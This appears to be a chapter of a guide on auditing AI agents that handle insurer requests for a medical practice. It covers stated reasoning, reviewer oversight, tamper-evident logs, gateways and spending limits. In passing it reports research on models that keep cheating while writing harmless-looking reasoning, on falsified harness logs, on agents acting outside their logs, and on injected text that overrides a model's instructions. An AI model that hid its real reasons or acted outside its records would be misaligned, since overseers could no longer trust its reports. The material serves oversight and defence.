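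A reviewer can learn more from what is in the recorded reasoning than from what is missing. Record 4 includes the assumption of one session a week, so she knows at once what to ask the physiotherapy clinic. But if the reasoning had not mentioned Mr Doyle's eagerness for a scan, she could not conclude that his eagerness had no influence.

A reviewer may accept a plausible explanation as a true one. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses written by other models. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, yet they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three accepted an argument that a particular character could cause a memory overflow, although two human experts had rejected it. The jury's labels for DeepSeek-14B's analyses matched the human labels in 42% of cases, whereas marking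 every analysis correct would have matched 53%. The models were small and the task was specialised, but the result is a reason for caution about using one model to certify another's reasons.

Rewarding good-looking reasons can make recorded reasons less trustworthy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who found that models penalised for bad reasoning during training still cheated but produced harmless-looking text. A vendor that trains its agent to write rationales that auditors like runs the same risk. The safest course is to store the rationale under a label such as "agent's stated reasoning" and keep the evidence for the decision in separate fields.

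### Better evidence for a reason

Reviewers can check two of those fields without knowing how the model works: the criterion the agent applied and the chart passage it relied on, both quoted exactly. Anyone who reads the insurer's six-week criterion beside Mr Doyle's physiotherapy letter can see that the letter doesn't show he met it. This comparison tests whether the recorded reason is good enough, even if it wasn't the agent's real one.

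An investigator can test whether the passage affected the answer by removing it and running the task again. Afolabi and colleagues did this with their exam questions, blanking out one element of the model's stated reasoning at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions, then deleted each concept from the question. The answer changed for 23.3% of them.

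Bolla and colleagues take this to mean that many of the cited reasons played no part in the answer. They also found that deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), and suggest that models reach some correct answers by shortcuts. A less troubling explanation is that a well-supported answer can stay the same when any single fact is deleted. If Dr Keane's note and the physiotherapy letter both documented six weeks, deleting either one would not change the answer, even if the agent had used both. An investigator should therefore remove overlapping passages together as well as separately.

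Even a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. The agent may have reacted to an obvious gap in the letter.

A useful test of Mr Doyle's request would have three parts. First, the investigator runs the agent on the original file 20 times, and it might enter "six weeks" in 19 of them. Second, the investigator deletes the session details and repeats the runs. If the agent still enters "six weeks" 17 times, the letter made little difference. Third, the investigator restores the letter and changes the insurer's criterion from six weeks to eight. If the agent now enters "eight weeks", it has been filling in whatever the insurer requires. That would be much more serious than one poor estimate, because it would affect every patient with an unclear letter.

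### Why a rerun may differ from the original

A single rerun would not have been enough. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the variation between an agent's runs to several layers of the system. The table applies its scheme to the MRI request.

| Source of variation | Example | What the practice needs for a fair rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among likely next words | "Six weeks" in one run, "unclear" in another | The model's settings and, where available, the starting value of its random-number generator |
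| The provider's computers | Slightly different probabilities for the same prompt | The same model version; control of the hardware, which customers of a hosted service rarely have |
| The material given to the model | A corrected letter, or new instructions | The full text the model received, including its instructions and list of tools |
| The software around the model | A timeout that triggers a second attempt | The software version, its rules for retries and the timing |
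| Other systems | The insurer's criteria have changed | Saved replies from those systems |

Random choice is the easiest source of variation to control. A developer can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always takes the most probable next word. Even then, hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the provider's servers are.

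Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting the huge number from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions inside the model. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals may determine which one the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may change.

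Engineers can make a model's outputs repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one small model, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that throughput fell by about 61.5%. A medical practice can't impose this setup on its vendor, and no exact rerun is possible once the vendor has retired the model.

The investigator should compare a set of new runs that include the passage with a set that omit it, rather than compare one new run with the original. If the agent enters "six weeks" in 80% of runs on identical material, about one rerun in five will differ by chance. The reruns should use saved replies instead of live connections, because otherwise the test could send the insurer another 20 requests for Mr Doyle's scan.

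### The Cigna PxDx case

A human signature is also an assertion, and it can mean little. The best-documented example doesn't involve a language model. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. PxDx compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses. If the claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a physician employed by Cigna, to sign.

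Former employees said that the physicians signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, physicians denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

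The system had a financial purpose as well as a clinical one. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, said it identified care that was unnecessary or even harmful. Reviewing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims until PxDx made them cheap to refuse. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

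Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That last point is fair, because PxDx handled claims rather than prior authorisation. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures, and it is unclear how many claims the system approved.

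Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of claims. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. The complaint repeats the 1.2-second average, so its figure probably isn't an independent measurement.

Each denial letter carried a physician's signature, so an auditor who had only the letters would have found nothing missing. The counts and times came from Cigna's internal records. They made it very hard to believe that a physician had considered each denial, though they could not establish whether any particular denial was wrong.

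### Measuring whether a review took place

The same arithmetic applies to people who approve an agent's requests. Suppose an employee at a billing company that checks requests for many practices approves 400 in an hour, or one every nine seconds. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, she could read 36 words of each file, with no time left to open it or think about it.

A reviewer who signs off 400 requests in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each. She could have divided that hour more sensibly, with two seconds on each of 380 routine requests and more than two minutes on each of the other 20, so the log needs to record the time spent on every case. It also needs four other measures, because an employee can leave a file open over lunch and the recorded time would include the break.

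| Measure | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | Whether the reviewer had the letter itself or only the agent's summary | She may not have read what was on the screen |
| Time open | The most time she could have spent on the case in this system | A file may stay open unattended, or she may have read the chart elsewhere |
| Changes made | What she corrected, with the text before and after | A correct request needs no changes |
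| Override rate: the share of cases in which she rejected or changed the agent's work | Whether she ever disagrees with the agent | A low rate may mean a good agent or a careless reviewer |
| Results on planted test cases | How many known errors she catches | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The first measure separates two problems that look the same in a list of approval times. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, which can affect even a reviewer who has the whole chart. The other is that the reviewer has no chart to check, which was the Cigna physicians' situation, according to their former colleagues. Training might help with automation bias, but a reviewer who never receives the chart needs a screen that shows it.

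If the screen opens with the agent's answer, such as "six weeks of physiotherapy completed", the reviewer may look at the letter only to confirm it. A practice could instead show her the criterion and the letter, ask her for the length of treatment, and then reveal the agent's answer. This takes longer, but the record then contains her own judgement, which anyone can compare with the agent's.

Planted cases are the only measure in the table with a known right answer. The company inserts requests with deliberate errors among the real ones and counts how many the reviewer stops. Suppose she catches 6 of 20, or 30%. With so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%, so the company should not judge her on one week's results. It must also count how often she rejects sound requests, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

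This result helps interpret the override rate. If she catches about 30% of errors and corrected 12 real ones among the 400 requests, there were probably about 40 in all, and 28 of them went to insurers uncorrected. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Leaving out a signature would be a poor test of an employee whose main job is to notice problems such as eight sessions that may not have spanned six weeks.

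The software must stop test cases from reaching an insurer, and the audit trail must label them so that nobody later mistakes an invented patient for a real one. Reviewers should know that the company uses test cases, but not which ones they are. The company also has to give reviewers enough time. Cigna's scorecards counted how many cases each physician cleared, and a company that rewards the same thing will probably get the same kind of review.

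## Keeping records complete and detecting changes to them

Approval times, override rates and an agent's stated reasons are useful to an auditor only if the log that holds them is reliable. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its records since the software wrote them. It is complete if no event is missing, and true if the events happened as the records describe.

The usual security techniques protect only a log's integrity. Suppose the practice's log holds one submission for Mr Doyle, at 09:15:24. If somebody later changes the time to 09:05, the log loses its integrity. If the agent also sent a second request that no software recorded, the log is incomplete, even though nobody has altered it. If the form never reached the insurer, the record is untrue, and protecting it from changes only preserves the error. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that an international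 standard for financial auditing makes a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the books include every event).

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain links each record to the one before it, so that a later change leaves a mismatch. In Sharif's draft, the software does the following each time it adds a record:

1. It takes the whole of the previous record, including the hash already stored there.
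2. It writes that record out in a fixed serialisation, meaning one agreed order of fields, spacing and number format. Without this step, two programs could write the same record differently and get different hashes.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the result, a value of 64 characters.
4. It stores that value in the new record, in a field called prev_hash.

As a formula, with record N as the new one:

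`prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(serialise(record N−1))`

The first record has no predecessor, so its field is empty. The table shows a cut-down log of Mr Doyle's request, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Event | Stored prev_hash | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:14:07, read the physiotherapy letter | none | 7c1e |
| B | 09:14:31, entered "six weeks", an estimate | 7c1e | b940 |
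| C | 09:15:24, submitted the request | b940 | 2fd8 |

After the refusal, someone at the practice changes record B from "an estimate" to "stated in the letter". The altered record has a different hash, say 51aa, but record C still holds b940. An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch at C and knows that someone has changed a record.

Deleting record C, the last in the log, is easier to hide. Records A and B still match, and no later record contains C's hash, 2fd8, so nothing in the log shows that C existed. If the practice's outside auditor received that hash on the evening of 3 March, she can tell that C is missing.

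Someone who controls the whole log can also rebuild it. After changing B, they replace the value stored in C with 51aa, which gives C a new hash, and continue this way to the end of the log. Every link then matches, so only a hash held elsewhere exposes the forgery. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise relies on someone holding a later record or a periodic statement of the chain's latest hash to detect removed records. A practice that deletes old records must keep enough of their hashes that the rest can still be checked.

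Under version 00 of Sharif's draft, somebody could also delete the record of an entire session, such as everything the agent did for Mr Doyle on 3 March, without breaking any other chain, because each session starts a new chain with an empty hash. The draft recommends storing each session's closing hash in a separate system, which would expose the deletion if the practice follows the advice.

### Signatures and changing keys

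Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature on a record, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An employee who can edit the log files but lacks the secret key can no longer rebuild the chain. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format, and each takes up only 64 bytes before encoding. Looking after the keys is more work, since somebody has to store them safely, replace them and withdraw any that leak. Sharif has the agent's own key sign the records, so whoever runs the agent can also sign a false history. A separate logging service with its own key would give more protection.

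An intruder who steals an ordinary signing key can forge old records as well as new ones. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the property that prevents the forging of old records and called it forward integrity. In a typical scheme, the logging program uses a secret key for a short period, derives the next key from it by a one-way calculation, and erases the old one. An auditor who holds the first key can derive all the later ones and check every entry, but an intruder who breaks in at 14:00 can't recover the key needed to forge a record from 09:14.

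*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and stops an intruder from reading entries written before the break-in or changing them undetected. It doesn't protect entries written after the break-in. The changing key also doesn't stop the practice itself from altering its own log undetected if it has kept a copy of the first key.

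### Merkle trees and outside anchoring

To prove that one record belongs to a hash chain, the practice must show the reviewer every later record up to a hash she trusts, and those records may concern other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record in a batch, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For a batch of 1,024 records, the practice can prove that Mr Doyle's submission was among them by supplying his record and ten hashes totalling 320 bytes. The reviewer uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the one the practice issued at the time.

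However, no root protects the records in a batch until the software closes it. The practice can also recompute a root as easily as a chain, so someone outside the practice has to hold a copy of the root.

Giving a root or latest hash to an outsider is called anchoring. The outsider could be a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time, or a transparency log, a public list that accepts additions but not changes. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked timestamps to work by Haber and Stornetta, and credits Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, with bringing Merkle logs to internet scale. A small practice could email the latest hash to its external auditor each evening. The hash reveals nothing useful about the patients. Until each evening's email is sent, the practice could still rewrite that day's records without detection.

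### What the Agent Flight Recorder tests found

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) builds and measures a system with all these layers. The system records eight kinds of information about each action, including the action the model proposed, the permission checks, any human approval, the effects and the party that delegated the task, but it leaves out the model's reasoning. The full contents go into a separate encrypted store, and the chain holds only their hashes. After every 100 events, the software computes a Merkle root, combines it with the root of the previous batch, and posts the result to a public blockchain.

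Researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often their verifier detected the tampering. In a fork, the operator shows two parties histories that start the same but later differ.

| | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | All layers, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit detected | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion detected | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
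| Reordering detected | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork detected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Median time per event | 20.3 µs | 48.2 µs | 48.8 µs | 47.6 µs |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 477 bytes | 512 bytes | 512 bytes |

The 90% figures reflect the weakness of record C, since the chain failed only at the last event. The Merkle tree avoided that failure partly because 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100, so the last event was always in a finished batch. A real log will usually end in an unfinished batch.

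The paper's abstract describes the time and storage in the last column as additions, but its results give them as totals. Compared with plain logging, the full system added about 240 bytes and 27 millionths of a second per event. That delay hardly matters when a call to an insurer may take a second. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 thousandths of a second, while the software closed a batch and signed the blockchain transaction. The same speed would let a forger recompute a chain of a million records in less than a minute.

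Anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The researchers measured the computing charge on a test network and assumed prices for the rest. At those prices, a practice that anchored its log every hour would pay about $60,000 a year on Ethereum and $20 on the cheaper network.

They didn't test a timestamping service for comparison, but they say that one, or a transparency log, may be simpler where the parties agree on it in advance. They also say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A practice and an insurer already have a contract and can name such a service in it, so a blockchain would probably add little for them.

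### The audit-trail library

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) focuses on a model's history within an organisation: its training data, tests, deployment and later changes. The paper's design has three layers, which capture events, store them and let auditors use them. It records human decisions, such as approvals or temporary exemptions from rules, in the same chain as technical events. A hospital investigating missed follow-up care could then see which version of a note-drafting tool was in use and who approved it.

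The researchers built a small open-source Python library to show that the design works. Software hooks record training runs and requests to a model, and managers enter the reason and scope of an approval through a command-line tool. A verifier recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. The paper describes the extra effort as modest but gives no measurements of speed, storage or detection, so the library is evidence only that the design is feasible.

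It also claims that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. This is too strong, because somebody could cut off the last entries, as with record C, and the remaining ones would still match. The claim depends on outside timestamping, which the paper mentions as an option for stronger deployments.

### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

Zhao proves that protecting an agent's own log, however well, cannot establish that the log is complete. An agent that submits requests A and B with permission and logs both produces the same log as one that also submits request C without permission and leaves it out. No test that uses only the log can tell the two cases apart. Hashes and signatures can't reveal the omission, because they cover the same two entries in both cases.

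*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the logs of agents that write code. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and the harness normally writes the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's log and made the harness falsify that log in 28 runs, omitting the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed verification every time. A second log, kept outside the harness, revealed all 28 falsifications.

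Logs also lose events without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its logs were missing tool calls the model had made, and nothing in them indicated a gap. Dai and colleagues also used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. The model found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and a model from a second company gave the same result.

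Mechanically comparing a record with a second log detects changes much more reliably than reading the record carefully. In one study, researchers altered one item in each of 115 records. The most reliable of three AI readers noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered records. Human readers, deciding by majority among three, noticed 37%. Mechanical comparison, using rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

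On an earlier set, the rules written beforehand wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model. The researchers reduced the false flags to one by adding exemptions after seeing the data. The second log also needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and took 2.78 times as much the way the researchers stored it. All the runs were coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so a clinic would have to write and test its own rules.

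A second log can also be wrong. In another test, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failing software test to a pass before either the model or its log received it. The outside log of messages to the model therefore recorded the same false result. A separate log of the programs that ran recorded the test's real exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs that contained one. For Mr Doyle's request, the equivalent evidence of submission is the insurer's receipt.

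### Recording calls at a gateway

The practice therefore needs a record from a component that the agent must pass through and can't edit. Complete mediation, an old principle in computer security, requires a check at every attempt to use a resource. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies this principle to each tool call. A gateway that checks every call is also the natural place to record it.

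For the imaging agent, the gateway would sit between the agent and the systems it uses. The gateway would hold the login for the insurer's system, so the agent couldn't submit anything directly. It could add entries to the log store but not change or delete them, and the agent would have no access to the store. The practice also has to block any route around the gateway. In 84 of their runs, Dai and colleagues put each agent on a network whose only exit was the logging software, and no outside connection succeeded.

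Numbering the calls makes some omissions visible. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a running number for each channel, assigned by software that the agents can't influence. If the practice's log goes from call 56 to call 58, somebody has to account for call 57. But the numbers cover only calls that reached the gateway. If the agent could open the insurer's website in a browser, it could submit a request there without leaving a gap in the numbering.

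Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit, and their system does not aim for complete records. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which code it is executing. This would make a bypass harder, but they leave it for future work.

### Entries before and after an action

A gateway that logs actions only after they finish can lose the record of an action that crashes it. It should therefore write one entry before it sends a request and another when the reply arrives. The first entry has to be safely in the log store before the gateway sends the request, or a crash could leave no record of the request.

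Suppose entry 57 reads "about to submit request for order 5531" and no second entry follows. The gateway may have crashed before sending the form, the insurer may have received the form but its reply was lost, or the reply may have arrived just as the log store failed. Staff can't tell from the log which happened. The agent should check the request's status with the insurer before trying again, because resubmitting could create a duplicate. The gateway can also attach the same reference to every attempt, so that an insurer whose system supports this can recognise a repeat.

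Sharif's draft requires an agent that restarts after a crash to add an error record documenting the gap. If a session never closed, the draft recommends that monitoring software add a closing record with the outcome "failure". That outcome describes the session, so an insurer may still have accepted a form the agent submitted during it.

### Reconciling 118 submissions with 120 receipts

Even a careful gateway log needs to be checked against records that somebody else keeps. Suppose the practice's log holds 118 submissions to one insurer in a week, and the insurer's list holds 120 receipts. Ms Reyes matches the two lists by receipt number and finds 115 pairs, three logged submissions without a receipt, and five receipts without a log entry. Comparing only the totals would have suggested two missing entries.

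| Mismatch | What she finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Logged, no receipt (1) | The connection failed and the form never arrived | Submits it |
| Logged, no receipt (1) | The agent sent it just before midnight on Sunday, and the insurer dated it Monday | Carries it over to the next week |
| Logged, no receipt (1) | The log has "success", but the insurer has no trace of the request | Submits it and reports a possible false entry |
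| Receipt, no log entry (2) | The software resent two forms after timeouts and logged each only once | Cancels the duplicates and has the logging fixed |
| Receipt, no log entry (2) | A colleague used the insurer's website | Adds manual entries |
| Receipt, no log entry (1) | The request came from the agent's account, and nobody can explain it | Opens an investigation |

Comparing only totals would have hidden most of these problems, because the totals would agree exactly in a week with three mismatches on each side. Two of the patients in the table had no request in progress, so the practice should compare individual records daily rather than at the end of the week.

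The unexplained receipt doesn't prove that the agent acted outside its log. Zhao describes a similar case in which a mail gateway recorded four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log recorded only three. He leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account. If the practice gives the agent a login that nobody else can use, one such receipt disproves the claim that every submission is in the log. To support that claim, the practice has to match every receipt to a log entry and show that no submission could be missing from the insurer's list.

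Other actions have to be checked against other records, such as the chart system's access log for which documents the agent opened and a bank statement for what it paid. The model's provider may keep copies of the calls to the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies, and every one matched the team's outside log exactly. No outside party has a record of the agent's decision to enter "six weeks", so reconciliation can't test it.

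### When logging fails

A log store can fill up, lose its connection or break, and the practice should decide beforehand what the agent does for each kind of failure. If only the outside anchoring service is down, the local log still works. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the agent carry on in this case, and accept that the period in which records could be rewritten without detection grows until the connection returns. That seems reasonable for imaging requests.

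If the log store can't accept entries, the gateway should stop sending the agent's requests. Otherwise anyone able to disable the log could have the agent act without a record. A small reserve store on the gateway can cover short interruptions, but the agent should stop after a set limit, such as 30 minutes. Staff also need a prompt alert. Sharif's draft allows up to an hour to alert the operator of a high-risk system to a broken chain. The imaging agent took less than three minutes over Mr Doyle's request, so at that pace it could send more than 20 others in that hour.

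Stopping the agent delays care, which matters more for some patients than others. Mr Doyle's scan can wait until the afternoon. A patient with new weakness in both legs and difficulty passing urine may have compressed nerves at the base of the spine and need a scan the same day. Urgent work like this should continue under a named person while the agent stays off. Ms Reyes should phone the insurer and record by hand the time, the patient, the request, the doctor who ordered it, the insurer's reference number and the reason for working outside the system.

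When the log store is back online, she enters the manual record with the times of both the call and the entry. She shouldn't backdate it to make the log look continuous. The gateway adds entries for the start and end of the outage. Before restarting the agent, the practice checks that period against the insurer's receipts, in case a request went out just as the log failed.

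## Kinds of spending limit and how they are enforced

The gateway that records the imaging agent's calls to other systems can also block a call that would cost too much. To set a limit, the practice first has to decide what the gateway should count, because an agent can cost the practice money through consumption, payments or commitments.

### Consumption, payments and commitments

Consumption is what an agent uses as it works, mainly computing time and databases that charge per lookup. Vendors usually add up these charges and bill later, so a fault can run for weeks before anyone notices unless software counts the charges as they occur.

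A payment is money leaving an account. If the physiotherapy clinic charges $25 for a copy of Mr Doyle's records and the agent pays by card, getting the money back depends on the clinic or the card company.

A commitment is an obligation that the agent creates, such as by ordering or approving a service. If the agent books a scanner slot with a $75 cancellation fee, no money moves that day, so a limit on payments wouldn't stop it from booking 40 slots and exposing the practice to $3,000 in fees. An insurer's agent that approved a $1,200 scan would similarly commit the insurer.

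The practice needs a separate count for each kind of spending, because the agent could book all 40 slots with a few dollars' worth of computing time. When a cancellation fee falls due, the software should move the $75 from commitments to payments to avoid counting it twice.

### Rate limits, permissions and approval thresholds

People often mistake other controls for spending limits. A rate limit, for example, caps only how often an agent acts. Even a limit of ten records requests a minute would let an agent spend $120,000 in an eight-hour day if each request cost $25.

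In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, permissions are separate from spending limits, so an agent with money left still needs permission to act.

An approval threshold sends larger payments to a person for approval. If staff must approve any fee above $40, the agent can still pay any number of $39 fees without approval. A practice will usually want all of these controls, but only a spending limit caps the total.

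### Forms of limit

| Form | Example for the imaging agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | No records fee above $40 | The agent pays 100 fees of $39 |
| Per task | No more than $60 on one imaging order | Restarting the task gives the agent another $60 |
| Per day or month | No more than $300 a day across all orders | One faulty task uses up the money by 9 a.m. |
| Per payee or category | No more than $100 a month to any one clinic | A clinic with two account names gets two allowances |
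| Shared | No more than $100 a day for the imaging and records agents together | Both agents spend the same money at once |

The limits work best together, with the gateway refusing any action that would break even one. A per-task limit keeps one faulty order from using up the day's budget, while the daily limit catches a fault that makes every order cost slightly too much.

A daily limit also needs a definition of "day". If the count resets at midnight, an agent with a $300 limit can spend $300 at 23:59 and another $300 two minutes later. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

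When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's spending should count against the first agent's budget too. Otherwise the imaging agent could get around its limit by delegating. *Agent libOS* charges each use to the process that incurred it and to every process above it.

### Why an instruction to the agent is not a limit

A practice could write "spend no more than $100 today" in the agent's instructions. The model would probably take this into account, but nothing would stop the next purchase if it didn't. A scanned letter might contain text that leads the model to ignore the instruction. The model also can't add up charges missing from its input, such as those made by another agent drawing on the same $100.

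Models are also poor judges of their own budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate their remaining budget as a range at each step of a task, and to warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents were only slightly better at this (a correlation of about 0.35). The experiment didn't test whether agents obey a cap in their instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about such caps. *BAGEN* also found that training can improve budget awareness, which could make an agent's early warnings more useful, but a warning doesn't block a payment.

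The check therefore has to run in software that the agent can't change. A limit in a settings file that the agent can edit offers little more protection than an instruction. At the practice, the gateway would hold the payment login, the limit and the running total. It would take each cost from the vendor's reply or the clinic's invoice, not from the agent's report of what it spent.

### The reservation algorithm

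Even a gateway that agents can't change may let them overspend if they share a budget. Suppose the imaging and records agents share a budget of $100 a day, have spent $90, and are each about to spend $8. The gateway checks the imaging agent's request, finds that $90 plus $8 is $98, and approves it. Before adding that payment to the total, the gateway checks the records agent's request, also gets $98, and approves that too. The agents' total spending for the day is then $106.

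A reservation prevents this by setting money aside before the agent acts:

1. **Estimate.** The gateway works out the most the action could cost.
2. **Reserve.** It checks whether the estimate fits within the limit, counting both money spent and money already reserved. If so, it adds the estimate to the reserved amount. Otherwise, it refuses the action.
3. **Act.** It sends the request.
4. **Settle.** When the true cost arrives, it adds that cost to the amount spent.
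5. **Release.** It removes the reservation, which makes any unused part available again.

The test in step 2 is:

`spent + reserved + estimate ≤ limit`

In this example, the imaging agent's purchase turns out to cost $7.40.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either request | $90.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| The gateway reserves $8 for the imaging agent | $90.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
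| The records agent asks for $8, and the gateway refuses | $90.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| The imaging agent's purchase settles at $7.40 | $97.40 | $0 | $2.60 |

The gateway must complete the check and the reservation in step 2 as one indivisible operation. If it starts checking the second request before recording the first reservation, both will pass again. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes the second request wait.

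*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared ways of enforcing a budget shared by several agents. Without a lock, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. Three other versions, including an ordinary counter with a lock, stayed within the budget in all 30. Khan, an independent researcher, was also testing his own software library, which prevents code with some of these mistakes from compiling. With a single agent, a four-line counter kept to the limit just as well.

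### Uncertain costs and outcomes

A reservation protects the limit only if the estimate is high enough. If the imaging agent's $8 purchase had cost $12, the total would have reached $102. A fixed records fee is easy to estimate, but the cost of a call to a language model depends on the length of its reply, so the software has to reserve enough for a long reply.

Reserving too much for each call ties up money that other agents could use. With $10 left and calls that cost $2 each, reserving four times the cost lets only one call run at a time. The default method in Khan's library reserved 6.2 times the true cost on average, though the median was about 2.5 times. A more exact method reserved 1.0 to 1.1 times the true cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. Costs are even harder to estimate for models that reason before answering, because the customer pays for reasoning text that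 may not appear in the reply. Khan reports that first estimates for these models have been wrong by a factor of ten.

A lost connection can also leave the gateway unable to determine whether a payment went through, as with a request to the insurer. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only when the software can establish that the action never started. When the outcome is ambiguous and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. This may delay a legitimate purchase, but releasing the money could let the agents spend it twice.

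A reservation for a commitment has to last as long as the obligation. The $75 for Mr Doyle's scanner slot should stay reserved until he has the scan or the practice cancels without charge, even if the agent finished its task weeks earlier.

### Budget controls on current platforms

Software for running agents often lacks a reliable limit. Khan collected 63 reports of agents exceeding their budgets, from 21 open-source projects, between 2023 and 2026. In the costliest, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. In another 28 cases, the project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Because Khan searched for projects with such problems, the catalogue can't show how common they are.

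The table summarises his account of the controls available.

| Control | What it does | Blocks or alerts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's maximum output setting | Caps the length of one reply | Blocks a longer reply, but not further calls |
| Budget actions on AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models | Withdraw access when spending crosses a threshold | Block, but can't separate agents in one session or cover other providers |
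| LiteLLM's proxy budgets | Cap spending at a gateway between the agent and the model providers | Block |
| AgentGuard | Stops the agent's program with an error when spending crosses a threshold | Blocks, but only after the call that crossed it |
| ATXP, a payment service | Rejects requests when the agent's wallet is empty | Blocks |
| Budget alerts in agent frameworks | Report spending that has already happened | Alert only |

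Apart from ATXP, these controls mainly cover model usage. A clinic's $25 records fee would not count towards a cap on the length of a model's reply and might not appear on the model provider's bill.

Khan describes other companies' products, which can change, so a practice should check the vendor's current documentation and then test the control. It could set a $1 limit on a test account, have two agents try to exceed it at once, and see how much they spend. If a control relies on billing data, the practice should also find out how often the data update. If they update hourly, an agent could keep spending for up to an hour after reaching the limit.

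### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

A gateway enforces the practice's limit, but the clinic and the payment companies can't see that limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, puts the user's limits into signed documents called mandates, which the other parties check for themselves. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which authorises one finalised purchase.

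| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
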